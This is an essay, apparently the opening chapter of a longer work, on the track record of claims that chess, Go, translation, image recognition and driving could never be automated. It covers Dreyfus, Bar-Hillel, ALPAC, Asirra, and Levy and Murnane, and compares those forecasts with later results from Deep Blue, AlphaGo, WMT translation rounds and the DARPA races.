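# The track record of claims that tasks could never be automated

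## How to read a "never" claim, and the cases of chess and Go

People have claimed that some tasks could never be automated for about as long as there have been computers. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have said this about chess, Go, translation, image recognition and driving in traffic, and machines now do all of these to some degree. A "never" claim can mean that a task is impossible for any computer, that it is impossible by the methods known at the time, or only that no machine will manage it for a very long time. A machine's success may refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

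A task is one piece of work, such as making a left turn. An occupation is a paid job made up of many tasks, so a machine can take over a task without replacing the occupation. A machine can also do a task differently from the way people do it. In 1997, commentators objected that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did not really think about chess. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, compared this to saying that aeroplanes do not really fly because they do not flap their wings.

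Programs also differ in where their skill comes from. With hand-written rules, a programmer states what the program should do in each situation. With search, the program computes the moves and replies that could follow and chooses on that basis. With learning, a training procedure fits the program's behaviour to examples or to the program's own practice, without anyone writing that behaviour out.

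### Dreyfus's four areas

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, studying the prospects for thinking machines. Journalists and AI researchers have been misquoting his resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), for most of the time since.

The paper starts from forecasts made in 1957 by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He also expected that by then computers would write music of considerable aesthetic value and most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Eight years later, Dreyfus found that chess programs played legal but poor games. In chess, as in problem solving, translation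 and pattern recognition, he saw quick success on the easy part of the task, then very little progress.

Dreyfus's explanation was that people handle information in ways that a digital computer cannot. They keep things at the edge of attention without examining them one by one, which he called fringe consciousness. They also tell the essential from the accidental and tolerate ambiguity until a situation forces them to resolve it. He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas by how much they depend on these abilities.

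| Area | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memory games, word-by-word dictionaries, mazes solved by trial and error | Programmable |
| II. Non-formal | Riddles, translating a natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | "totally intractable" |
| III. Simple formal | Nim, tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, Go, theorems in branches of mathematics that no mechanical procedure can settle | "amenable to only a small extent" |

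Dreyfus wrote that significant progress in Areas II and IV would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing prototype. That is a strong claim, since it covers every digital computer and every program anyone might write for one. It also varies by task. Dreyfus ruled out translation entirely but allowed that chess, Go and hard theorem-proving could be automated to a "small extent", and he conceded that the difference between Areas III and IV "need not be absolute".

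The rules of chess are as exact as those of checkers, but a position allows about thirty moves, each of those allows about thirty replies, and the number of possible games soon becomes too large for any machine to follow. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) recounts his estimate that a computer running at one megahertz would need 10⁹⁰ years to follow them all.

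A program must therefore ignore most branches, and it chooses which ones by using heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search but sometimes fail. Dreyfus observed that all the heuristics then in use either threw away some good moves or let the tree keep growing. Simon planned to find better ones by studying chess masters, but Dreyfus thought the masters had none to offer. He pointed to a transcript, which Simon himself had used, of a player thinking aloud. The player starts with "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook" and only then begins to work through moves and replies. Simon estimated that a human player considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so this player probably hadn't checked every piece before noticing the rook. Dreyfus called working through moves "counting out" and noticing "zeroing in", and held that zeroing in draws on cues from all over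 the board that the player never lists. He took the idea partly from Michael Polanyi, the philosopher of tacit knowledge, who wrote "We can know more than we can tell" about skill that people have but cannot put into words.

If experts cannot state their judgement, nobody can write it down as heuristics. Dreyfus added that the attempt would be circular. To evaluate a position, a program needs a definition of "danger". But whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is near, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A person makes the notion as precise as the moment requires, but Dreyfus argued that a program must either cut the definition short and play crudely, or keep refining it forever and never make a move.

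### What Dreyfus said about chess, and what others said he said

The paper can be read as making a practical claim or a claim of principle. For finite formal games such as chess, Dreyfus called his objection "only a practical" one, because a machine could in principle calculate the whole tree of moves. But on the previous page he wrote that there would always be games "that people can win and machines cannot", and a few pages later he argued that the limits of a heuristic chess program would become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

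A different sentence became famous: "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". It continues with a remark that the world championship was only two years away, a dig at Simon's deadline. The sentence described the programs of 1965, and was a little harsh even as a description, because the paper itself quotes an account of two "passable amateur games" by an IBM program of 1957.

In 1967 Dreyfus played chess at MIT against a program by Richard Greenblatt and lost. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher there, had arranged the game. A newsletter for the field printed the moves with Dreyfus's "amateur chess" sentence as the only comment, and Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) asked whether Dreyfus would have stated it if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

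Papert's memo is ill-tempered, but several of its arguments have lasted. Papert objected that Dreyfus called a task impossible because a particular method had failed, and that he drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of their first decade without asking what one a million times larger might do. Papert also rejected Dreyfus's distinction between checkers and chess. Checkers offers about 7 legal moves a turn and chess about 30, which is a difference of quantity. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert calculated that even at five moves a turn, this would mean more than 32 trillion sequences, or a year's work at one per microsecond. So checkers programs, like chess programs, searched only part of their game, yet they played well.

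Papert then argued that if Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development, Dreyfus's way of locating the limits of computers had already failed once. If it did not count, the limits might lie beyond the play of most people, and it was hard to call anyone deluded for trying to reach them. He thought a sensible discussion should separate what no finite machine can do from what people cannot yet do because they lack theory, money or talented programmers. On this view, Dreyfus had mistaken an obstacle of the second kind for one of the first.

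Meanwhile, a story spread that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess, and *Newsweek* printed it in 1997. Martin and Williams traced it to a remark in the RAND paper about a single game in October 1960, which a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. The story turned this remark into a prediction about all future computers.

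Dreyfus had a chance to answer on 12 May 1997, the day after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. On the American television programme The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said that sceptics would now start moving the goalposts, and that thirty years earlier Dreyfus had been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus read out the "amateur chess" sentence, said it described the situation in 1965, and said he had always held that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. He accepted performance as the test, but argued that chess is so separate from the rest of life that success at it is no evidence of what machines can do in the everyday world. Dennett challenged him to name things that a robot then under construction at MIT would never do. Dreyfus answered that it would not understand natural language if its makers programmed it with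 symbolic rules, but he saw no reason why a computer simulating the brain's neurons should not be intelligent.

Martin and Williams agree with Dreyfus on the narrow question of whether his 1965 paper says that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and treats chess as such a problem. They also find that he went further than he later remembered, since the table lists chess among "uncomputable games" and he thought the search for good heuristics was doomed. This seems right, and it makes the 1997 defence true but incomplete. The 1965 paper also forecast that digital computers would in practice make only small headway at chess, and that forecast was wrong.

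### How Deep Blue won

Simon's forecast was also wrong, since the computer champion took forty years to arrive instead of ten. Deep Blue won the May 1997 match by 3½ points to 2½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. The win still surprised people who knew the field. The year before, McDermott had told an introductory class on artificial intelligence that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

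The way it won supports more of Dreyfus's argument than the result suggests. *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build the machine, describes the history. For about three decades most researchers tried to make programs examine only the lines a human would find meaningful, and this approach "never really made progress". In the late 1970s a program from Northwestern University did much better by generating every legal move and looking ahead as far as the hardware allowed. Each additional ply (one move by one side) added 200 to 300 rating points, enough to win about four games in five against the shallower version.

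Deep Blue typically looked 12 plies ahead in all variations and 40 or more in selected ones. It scored the resulting positions by adding up the values of the pieces and extra points for where they stood. Hsu thought this scoring was probably no better than a middling amateur's judgement of a single position, but applying it to some 200 million positions a second was enough to beat Kasparov.

So nobody had extracted the master's judgement and written it down. Dreyfus was right about that step. He also knew that a program could search to a limited depth and stop, because the best checkers program of his day did so, but he thought chess was too large for this method. He left out the growth of computing power, an omission Papert had complained about.

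Martin and Williams describe a way for human skill to enter a program that Dreyfus had not considered. The program can use records of what experts did, without the experts having to explain it. Deep Blue stored 700,000 past grandmaster games. When a position had come up before, it gave a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen and won with, and sometimes it played such a move without searching. Hsu attributes Deep Blue's play in 1997 mostly to search, so the use of expert records probably explains less about Deep Blue than about the programs that later mastered Go.

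Some critics retreated to the argument that machines do not play chess the way people do. Dennett answered in MIT Technology Review (2007) that nobody, including Kasparov, knows how Kasparov's brain finds its moves, so nobody can say that the methods are so very different. Even if the critics are right about the methods, their argument does not support a claim about how well computers could play.

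### Go

Dreyfus had put Go in the same area as chess, and after Deep Blue's victory it became the favourite example of a game that computers could not play. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to enclose territory and to capture each other's stones by surrounding them. In July 1997 The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, as saying "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and that it might take even longer. This is the weakest kind of claim, because it is only about time, and it is hedged with "may". David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, made a claim about method, saying that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program would have to "play smart like a person".

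They had good reason, given how weak the programs of the day were. The University of Alberta's *Computer Go Game Records* notes that in an exhibition that year, a professional of the lowest rank beat Handtalk, a leading program, after letting it start with 25 extra stones on the board.

Chess methods failed at Go for two reasons. The first is that Go has far more possible sequences of moves. The New York Times gave an average of 35 legal moves a turn in chess and about 200 in Go. After four moves there are 1.5 million possible sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go, and after fourteen there are roughly 4 × 10²¹ in chess and 10³² in Go. Even with clever pruning, a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to look fourteen moves ahead once.

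The other reason is that looking ahead would not have helped much, because the program could not judge who was winning in the positions it reached. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough answer. Go stones are all identical, and the outcome depends on which groups are "alive", meaning safe from capture. One more stone can decide whether a large group survives. Fotland's program used hand-written knowledge to deal with this: about 1,100 patterns, each with suggested moves, and some 200 strategic notions such as "attack a weak group". It was still much weaker than a decent human player.

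Some people expected success much sooner than Hut did. In 1997 Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach the rank of 1-dan, a strong amateur level. John Tromp, a researcher of about that level, found the answers so optimistic that he offered to bet against them, according to computer-go.info. Cook accepted, and Tromp bet $1,000 on a "not yet" claim, that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He was right, and won the match in 2010 by four games to nil, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*.

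Hsu went further in 2007, forecasting in IEEE Spectrum that a Go machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years and that brute force would achieve it. He said that all the leading Go programmers disagreed. The oldest and boldest remark about method dates from 1965, the year of Dreyfus's paper, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *New Scientist* that Go would be harder to program than chess, and that one would have to formalise the principles of good strategy "or to design a learning programme". The blog Isegoria reproduces the passage.

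The first real advance came from neither rules nor learning. In January 2006 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone won its first tournament with a method that Coulom named Monte Carlo tree search. Jonathan Schaeffer and two colleagues explained it in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*. The program repeats the same round many thousands of times:

1. It goes down its tree of moves to a position at the edge.
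2. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It records who won, adds that result to the tally of every position on the path back to the start, and forgets the moves themselves.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

If random play after move A wins 73 percent of the time and random play after move B wins 54 percent, then A is probably the better move. The program also uses these win rates to search promising lines more deeply. It never has to judge an unfinished position, which nobody had been able to program, because it plays each game to the end, where the rules determine the winner. In its simplest form, it contains no knowledge of Go beyond those rules. Fotland was right that brute force would not work, but the method that did work was little like human play.

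Progress was quick for a few years and then slowed. In 2009 a program of this kind beat a world-class professional on a small 9-by-9 board. By 2014 Crazy Stone could beat a top professional on the full board with a head start of four stones, which put it at about the level of a very strong amateur. By then Schaeffer thought it plausible that a computer would soon beat the grandmasters. "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn't happen in my lifetime," he told IEEE Spectrum.

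AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, closed the remaining gap by guiding the search with neural networks, which are learned programs loosely modelled on the brain's cells. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds. A policy network proposes likely moves, so the search has fewer branches to follow. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop early. Both greatly reduce the search. At the averages the paper cites, 250 choices a turn over 150 turns, the full tree has roughly 10³⁶⁰ lines of play, against 10¹²³ in chess. The networks learned first from millions of moves by human players and then from games AlphaGo played against itself.

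In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, as Google Research's *AlphaGo* reports. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Many people had thought this was at least ten years away, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. A few months later AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The reporter who had quoted Hut in 1997 went back to him for an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, and Hut told him, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction." Hut had predicted a hundred years and it took nineteen, so his estimate was about five times too long, whereas Simon's had been four times too short. Hsu predicted the date correctly but was wrong about the method.

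AlphaGo's success is stronger evidence against Dreyfus's position than Deep Blue's was. Its policy network does something very similar to zeroing in, and nobody had to put a master's intuition into words to build it. Tacit knowledge may well be impossible to state as rules, but AlphaGo learned enough of it from examples and practice. In 1965 Dreyfus had placed his hopes in machines that were not digital, and AlphaGo ran on digital hardware, though by 1997 he had allowed for machines that imitate neurons. What AlphaGo learned was still narrow. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in the same Deccan Herald article that it needed millions of examples and could not transfer its skill even to a similar game with different rules.

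Go programs now play well above the level of the best professionals, but they still have blind spots. In work published in 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat the leading program, KataGo, in most games by exploiting its misjudgement of large ring-shaped groups of stones. A strong amateur then learned to do the same unaided. Attempts up to 2024 to train the weakness away succeeded only in part.

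## Translation and image recognition

Dreyfus counted translating a natural language and recognising varied patterns as "totally intractable" for digital computers. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already argued the point about translation in more detail. He had worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s and wanted the field to pursue an achievable goal.

### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

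In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), an appendix to his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel argued only that translation could not be both fully automatic and high quality. "Fully automatic" meant that nobody corrects the output, and "high quality" meant comparable to the work of a qualified human translator. The survey also covers partly mechanised translation of high quality, which he thought attainable in the near future.

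In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the text continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and most languages have a different word for each, so a translator has to choose. Grammar does not help, because both senses are nouns and fit the sentence equally well. Readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big these things are, and a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. They also assume ordinary circumstances rather than a fairy tale. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

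Bar-Hillel was arguing against a proposal, circulated by the mathematician Warren Weaver in 1949, that a program could determine the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text, but not for a machine that has only the text. He gave a second example to show how nearby words can mislead. A program that picks the sense of "pen" by looking for related words will correctly choose the writing instrument in "The pen was in the inkstand", but will wrongly choose it again in "The inkstand was in the pen".

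Bar-Hillel's colleagues first asked why nobody could give a translation machine the knowledge it lacked. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical", because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all. He conceded that a machine might make the same inferences, and objected only that nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

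Because of that concession, Bar-Hillel's argument supports only a claim about the methods known in 1960, although its most famous phrase, "no imaginable program", sounds like a claim about every computer. He concluded that such translation was out of the question "for the foreseeable future". Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, writing that it seemed "quite certain" to a small but growing minority, himself included, that unaided machine translation would "never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

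He accepted that a whole article might contain no sentences like the one about the pen, but argued that as long as they turn up sometimes, someone has to check the output. He also warned against extrapolating from early success, because he expected the last 20 percent to take many times the effort of the first 80 and a few percent to stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

### What ALPAC concluded

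In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation. In its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, the committee defined machine translation as going from source text to useful translation without human translating or editing. On that definition, it found that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific writing and that none was "in immediate prospect", as Nelson (1967) reported in *Science*. People often remember the report as a finding that machine translation is impossible, but the committee did not claim that.

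The rest of the case was largely economic. The committee found no shortage of human translators, and found that correcting machine output took longer and cost more than ordinary translation. It recommended funding research in linguistics, including work with computers, and tools to help translators. Hutchins (1996), who reviewed the wording thirty years later, notes that the report proper runs to only 34 pages and that some of its twenty appendices had as much impact, particularly John Carroll's study of how to evaluate translations. ALPAC's sentence was sound as a forecast, since decades passed before unedited machine translation of general text was good enough for much more than getting the gist.

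### How programs got past the pen

The programs that eventually improved on this learned from existing translations, without an encyclopedia written for them. In the late 1980s researchers at IBM began training a program on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate an English sentence *e*, a program of this type looks for the French sentence *f* that maximises P(*f*) × P(*e* | *f*). The first factor is the probability that *f* would occur in French, and the second is the probability that *e* would be its English translation. The program estimates both from counts in the training text. Google Translate used a similar method from 2006. Such programs mostly looked at short runs of words, so they could learn that "pen" near "ink" is a writing instrument, but they had little information to use when the clue was two sentences away or depended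 on which object was inside which.

Neural networks, which Google adopted for translation in 2016, use much more of the context. The network turns each word into a list of numbers, then repeatedly adjusts those numbers based on the other words and their order, so "pen" gets different numbers in a passage about a child's toys than in one about a letter. During training, the network's settings change whenever its output differs from a human translator's version.

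Large language models add a further stage, in which they learn to predict the next word across an enormous amount of ordinary text before anyone asks them to translate. Predicting well requires them to learn a good deal about the world the text describes. Nobody has to enter the fact that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens, because in the training text toys are often in playpens and boxes are almost never inside writing pens.

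Bar-Hillel was right that the sentence cannot be translated without outside knowledge, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to supply it fact by fact. In one section of his survey, he criticised those who overestimated statistics, which turned out to be the approach that worked. Weaver's proposal to use the surrounding words also worked, once programs had learned enough from other texts to interpret them.

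### Human judgements in 2025 and 2026

The main public comparison of translation systems takes place every year at the WMT conference. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which covered 60 systems. People judged up to about 20 of them in each of 16 language pairs. The organisers picked harder documents where they had enough material. For 14 pairs, annotators marked each error as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100, without being told which translations were human.

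 The table gives the average scores for some of these pairs.

| Language pair | Best machine system | Its score | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Czech to German | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Chinese | Algharb | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 87.5 |
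| English to Maasai | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, while the human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that had them. For several pairs, beating the human translations meets Bar-Hillel's standard of a qualified human translator, at least on average scores. It doesn't show that a system can beat the best translators. Professional agencies produced the human translations, but Kocmi and colleagues point out that these did not necessarily go through the editing that a published or sworn translation gets.

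*REBEAL* (2026) reports that the human version ranked first in five of six WMT comparisons in 2022 and 2023, and that the best machine outscored it in all three in 2024. But *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the 2026 scores from human annotators, found that translations people had written from scratch came first overall. That ranking is only a rough guide, since annotators judged different systems on different texts and human translations were available for only six of the sixteen language pairs in the analysis. The test had also become harder, with many documents that included video or screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on documents with text alone and 74.7 on the others.

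Machine translation remains weak for languages with little training data, though it is hard to say how weak. In 2025 some systems produced Swahili when asked to translate into Maasai. The Maasai scores may be unreliable, because even the human translation got less than 10 out of 100 and the four annotators agreed poorly. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, reports that the score for translating 64 lower-resource languages to and from English rose from 68 to 93 between two versions of the company's model. But other language models assigned those scores, and automatic scoring can be badly wrong for such languages. Kanojia and colleagues found that widely used scoring programs sometimes gave fluent Russian a higher score than a correct translation into Kazakh.

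Bar-Hillel thought literature was the hardest case. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he wrote that translating a novel well takes imagination, creative ability and knowledge of the author's life and culture. In the 2025 WMT round, literary texts got the highest scores of any type. This is limited evidence against his view, because the English source was two chapters of an amateur story and the organisers had not selected the literary texts for difficulty. The organisers also note that annotators looking for errors may give high marks to an error-free translation that loses the author's voice.

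Sentences like the one about the pen still cause translation errors. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples that people can translate and most leading models cannot. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." A Czech translation has to mark the nurses' sex, and the men's record implies that they are men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated them as women. On a text-only selection of 911 examples, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 37 to 44 percent, depending on which model checked the translations. These pass rates don't measure how often models fail on ordinary text, because contributors could submit an example only if nearly all the models they tried had failed it.

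When Zouhar and colleagues gave the models hints about what to watch out for, the average pass rate rose from 7 percent to 90 percent. Some of these hints practically gave away the answer, but the result suggests that the models often had the information they needed and did not apply it without prompting. Bar-Hillel's advice to keep a person checking the output therefore still holds wherever a rare mistake would have serious consequences.

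### Translators' jobs

Machines now do much of the translating, but they have not eliminated the occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of interpreters and translators would grow by about 2 percent from 2024 to 2034, slightly less than employment as a whole. That figure includes interpreters, who work with speech and often in person, so it may hide a decline among people who translate documents.

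There are signs that machine translation has hurt translators. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. It estimated that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. In a survey by the UK's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36 percent of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to reply, but the survey covers falls in income that job counts would miss.

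### Cats, dogs and birds

Early expectations for computer vision were too optimistic. In 1966 Papert, later Dreyfus's critic, planned a summer project in which MIT students would build "a significant part of a visual system". In 1999 Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, said that vision programs were "easily derailed by faces, trees, and mountains". Like Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess, this was a description of existing programs, not a prediction. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a program that could find faces in images in real time, which made faces much less of an obstacle.

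In 2007 Microsoft researcher Jeremy Elson and colleagues introduced Asirra, a test for keeping automated programs out of websites. It showed twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asked the user to pick out the cats. After consulting the literature and vision experts at Microsoft, they wrote that without a significant advance in the field, programs would have difficulty classifying more than 60 percent of the photographs correctly. A program guessing at random would pass the test once in 4,096 attempts, and one that classified 60 percent of photographs correctly would pass about once in 459.

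| Year | Program | Photographs classified correctly | Chance of passing a 12-photograph test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The difficult threshold, according to Asirra's designers | 60% | 0.2% |
| 2008 | Philippe Golle's classifier | 82.7% | 10% |
| 2014 | Pierre Sermanet's winning entry in a Kaggle contest | 98.9% | about 88% |

Golle passed the threshold within about a year by applying a standard learning method to the colours and textures of the photographs. No significant advance had taken place by then, so the designers' estimate was wrong even with that condition. The advance came later, and Sermanet's entry used it.

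Until 2012, programmers working on image recognition usually decided which features of an image a program should measure, such as edges or textures, and the program learned only how to combine them. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that learned the features as well, using 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from a labelled collection called ImageNet. Networks of this general type had existed since the 1980s, but they had lacked enough examples and fast enough hardware. With five guesses per picture, the network missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the best rival.

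Even specialists did not immediately see how much would follow. That same month, October 2012, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision, published an essay about a photograph of Barack Obama. In it, a man weighs himself while Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale and the people around them laugh. To get the joke, a viewer has to know how scales work, what the man can and cannot see, and why it is funny for a president to do this. Karpathy concluded that the field was "really, really far away" from a program that could understand the joke. He gave no date and did not say it was impossible.

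In "Tasks", an xkcd webcomic from September 2014, a programmer says that checking whether a photograph was taken in a national park will take a few hours, but that checking whether it shows a bird will need "a research team and five years". Within a month, the photo site Flickr released a working demonstration of both. Flickr already had a research team and drew on years of earlier work, so the joke was less wrong than the quick release suggests.

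Karpathy later provided the human benchmark for ImageNet by labelling 1,500 of the test pictures himself, with an error rate of 5.1 percent. Programs from a Microsoft team beat that in 2015, first with 4.9 percent and then with 3.6 percent. Programs could therefore match a trained person at sorting photographs into a fixed list of categories, many of them breeds of dog. Understanding a scene like the one with the scale is a different task that required models that learn from images and text together. Such models can now often explain a visual joke, although Karpathy's photograph is no longer a fair test because so many people have explained it online.

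These models still make mistakes that a child would not. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, An Vo and colleagues (2025) showed leading models of the time pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as an animal with an extra leg or an Adidas-style logo with four stripes instead of three, and asked them to count the legs or stripes. The models were right about 17 percent of the time, and mostly gave the usual number instead. Knowing what is usual helps a program work out that John's toy box is in a playpen, but here it led the models to overlook what was in the picture.

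## Driving in traffic

A driver has to recognise what is on the road, guess what it will do next and act within a second or two. In the early 2000s, driving in traffic was a favourite example of work that computers could not take over. The best-known version, a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic, comes from the labour economists Frank Levy of MIT and Richard Murnane of Harvard.

### Levy and Murnane's test

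Levy and Murnane (2004), in *The New Division of Labor*, asked what well-paid work would be left for people as computers spread. They set out their answer again in a paper adapted from the book, *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005). Computers execute rules, they reasoned, so a computer can replace a person at a task only under two conditions:

1. Someone can put the information that the task requires into a form a computer can use.
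2. Someone can express the processing of that information as rules.

The rules can be deductive or inductive. Deductive rules follow from the logic of the task, as when an airport kiosk checks whether a credit card number matches one in the reservation database. Inductive rules are equations estimated from past cases. Statisticians at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae used a large sample of approved mortgages to estimate how well fourteen items on the application predicted a default within four years. Mortgage brokers' software then applied the equation to new applicants. Levy and Murnane counted neural networks as inductive rules, so their argument already covered learned programs.

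Levy and Murnane thought the left turn failed both conditions. The driver uses sights and sounds from the street and the pavement, and the feel of the brake pedal and the steering wheel, all of which is hard to represent in a computer. They also thought it unlikely that anyone could work out the rules, even if engineers solved that problem, because driving relies on tacit knowledge, as riding a bicycle does. They called such tasks "pure pattern recognition" and wrote that "at least today" neither kind of rule could capture them.

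This claim was about the methods known at the time and included no date. Levy and Murnane had already written in the book that the boundary between human and computer work "shifts" as computer science advances. But they expected the overall pattern to last for some time and based their advice about schooling on it.

Counting neural networks as rules made the argument a fairer account of what computers can do, but less useful for prediction. Any working program follows rules in this broad sense, so a task is shown to meet the test's conditions as soon as a computer can do it. The test helps explain why driving was hard to automate in 2004, but it could not be used to predict how long that would last.

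### Other versions of the claim

The argument grew out of joint work with David Autor, another MIT economist. In a 2001 draft, the three held that computers inherently need step-by-step procedures, and that this need does not just reflect how the industry developed. That is close to a claim about every computer. In a footnote, they acknowledged that neural networks had some commercial uses but said the networks had played little part in the changes of the previous three decades. This was a fair account of that period, but neural networks played a larger part in the decades that followed.

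According to another footnote in the draft, driving is hard for computers partly because of how people built the roads. If robots had come before cars, engineers would probably have designed a navigation system that relied less on sight. On existing roads, automated driving seemed to require computers that could see about as well as people.

The published version of *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defines a task as "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. It gives driving through city traffic as an example of a non-routine task, because nobody could "at present" write such rules for the seeing and moving it requires.

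Ten years later, Autor and Dorn (2013) made a stronger claim in *How Technology Wrecks the Middle Class*. They wrote that driving a truck through city traffic was "mind-bogglingly complex" for computers and that workers who do such tasks "can't be replaced by robots". They also wrote that what a computer can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for each contingency. This leaves out rules estimated from data, which Levy and Murnane had included. By then Google had been testing driverless cars in public for several years.

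In a section of *Dancing with Robots* headed "What Computers Don't Do (Yet)", Levy and Murnane (2013) noted that Google's self-driving car relied on hand-edited maps of a limited number of roads and on a human driver for emergencies. They also doubted that computers had enough common sense for city driving. If a softball rolls into the road, a laser sensor detects a small, harmless object, but an experienced driver brakes because a child may be chasing it.

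Other writers have tended to drop the "yet". Levy and Murnane originally wrote that a driver turning left has so much to take into account that it is "hard to imagine the set of rules" a computer would need, according to Farnam Street's *The Glass Cage*, which reproduces the passage from Nicholas Carr's book of that name. A 2005 headline from MIT's own news office, *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*, turned Levy and Murnane's argument into a flat prediction.

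Edward Betts's online collection of extracts, *Frank Levy and Richard Murnane*, includes several later retellings of their claim. In *Race Against the Machine*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee wrote that the book "asserts that it is not automatable". Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *Homo Deus* that truck driving was the book's example of a job that "could not possibly be automated in the foreseeable future". Harari repeated Levy and Murnane's phrase "hard to imagine", but he turned a single task into an occupation and made the claim sound more certain than theirs. Neither extract mentions that Levy and Murnane expected the boundary to shift.

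### From the desert to the city

When the book came out, the evidence supported its claim. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars for the driverless vehicle that completed a course in the Mojave Desert fastest. None got even a tenth of the way. The agency held two more races over the next few years.

| Race | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | The best vehicle covered just over 7 miles |
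| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | Five vehicles finished; Stanford's Stanley won in just under 7 hours |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a former air force base, with other traffic | Six vehicles finished; Carnegie Mellon's Boss won |

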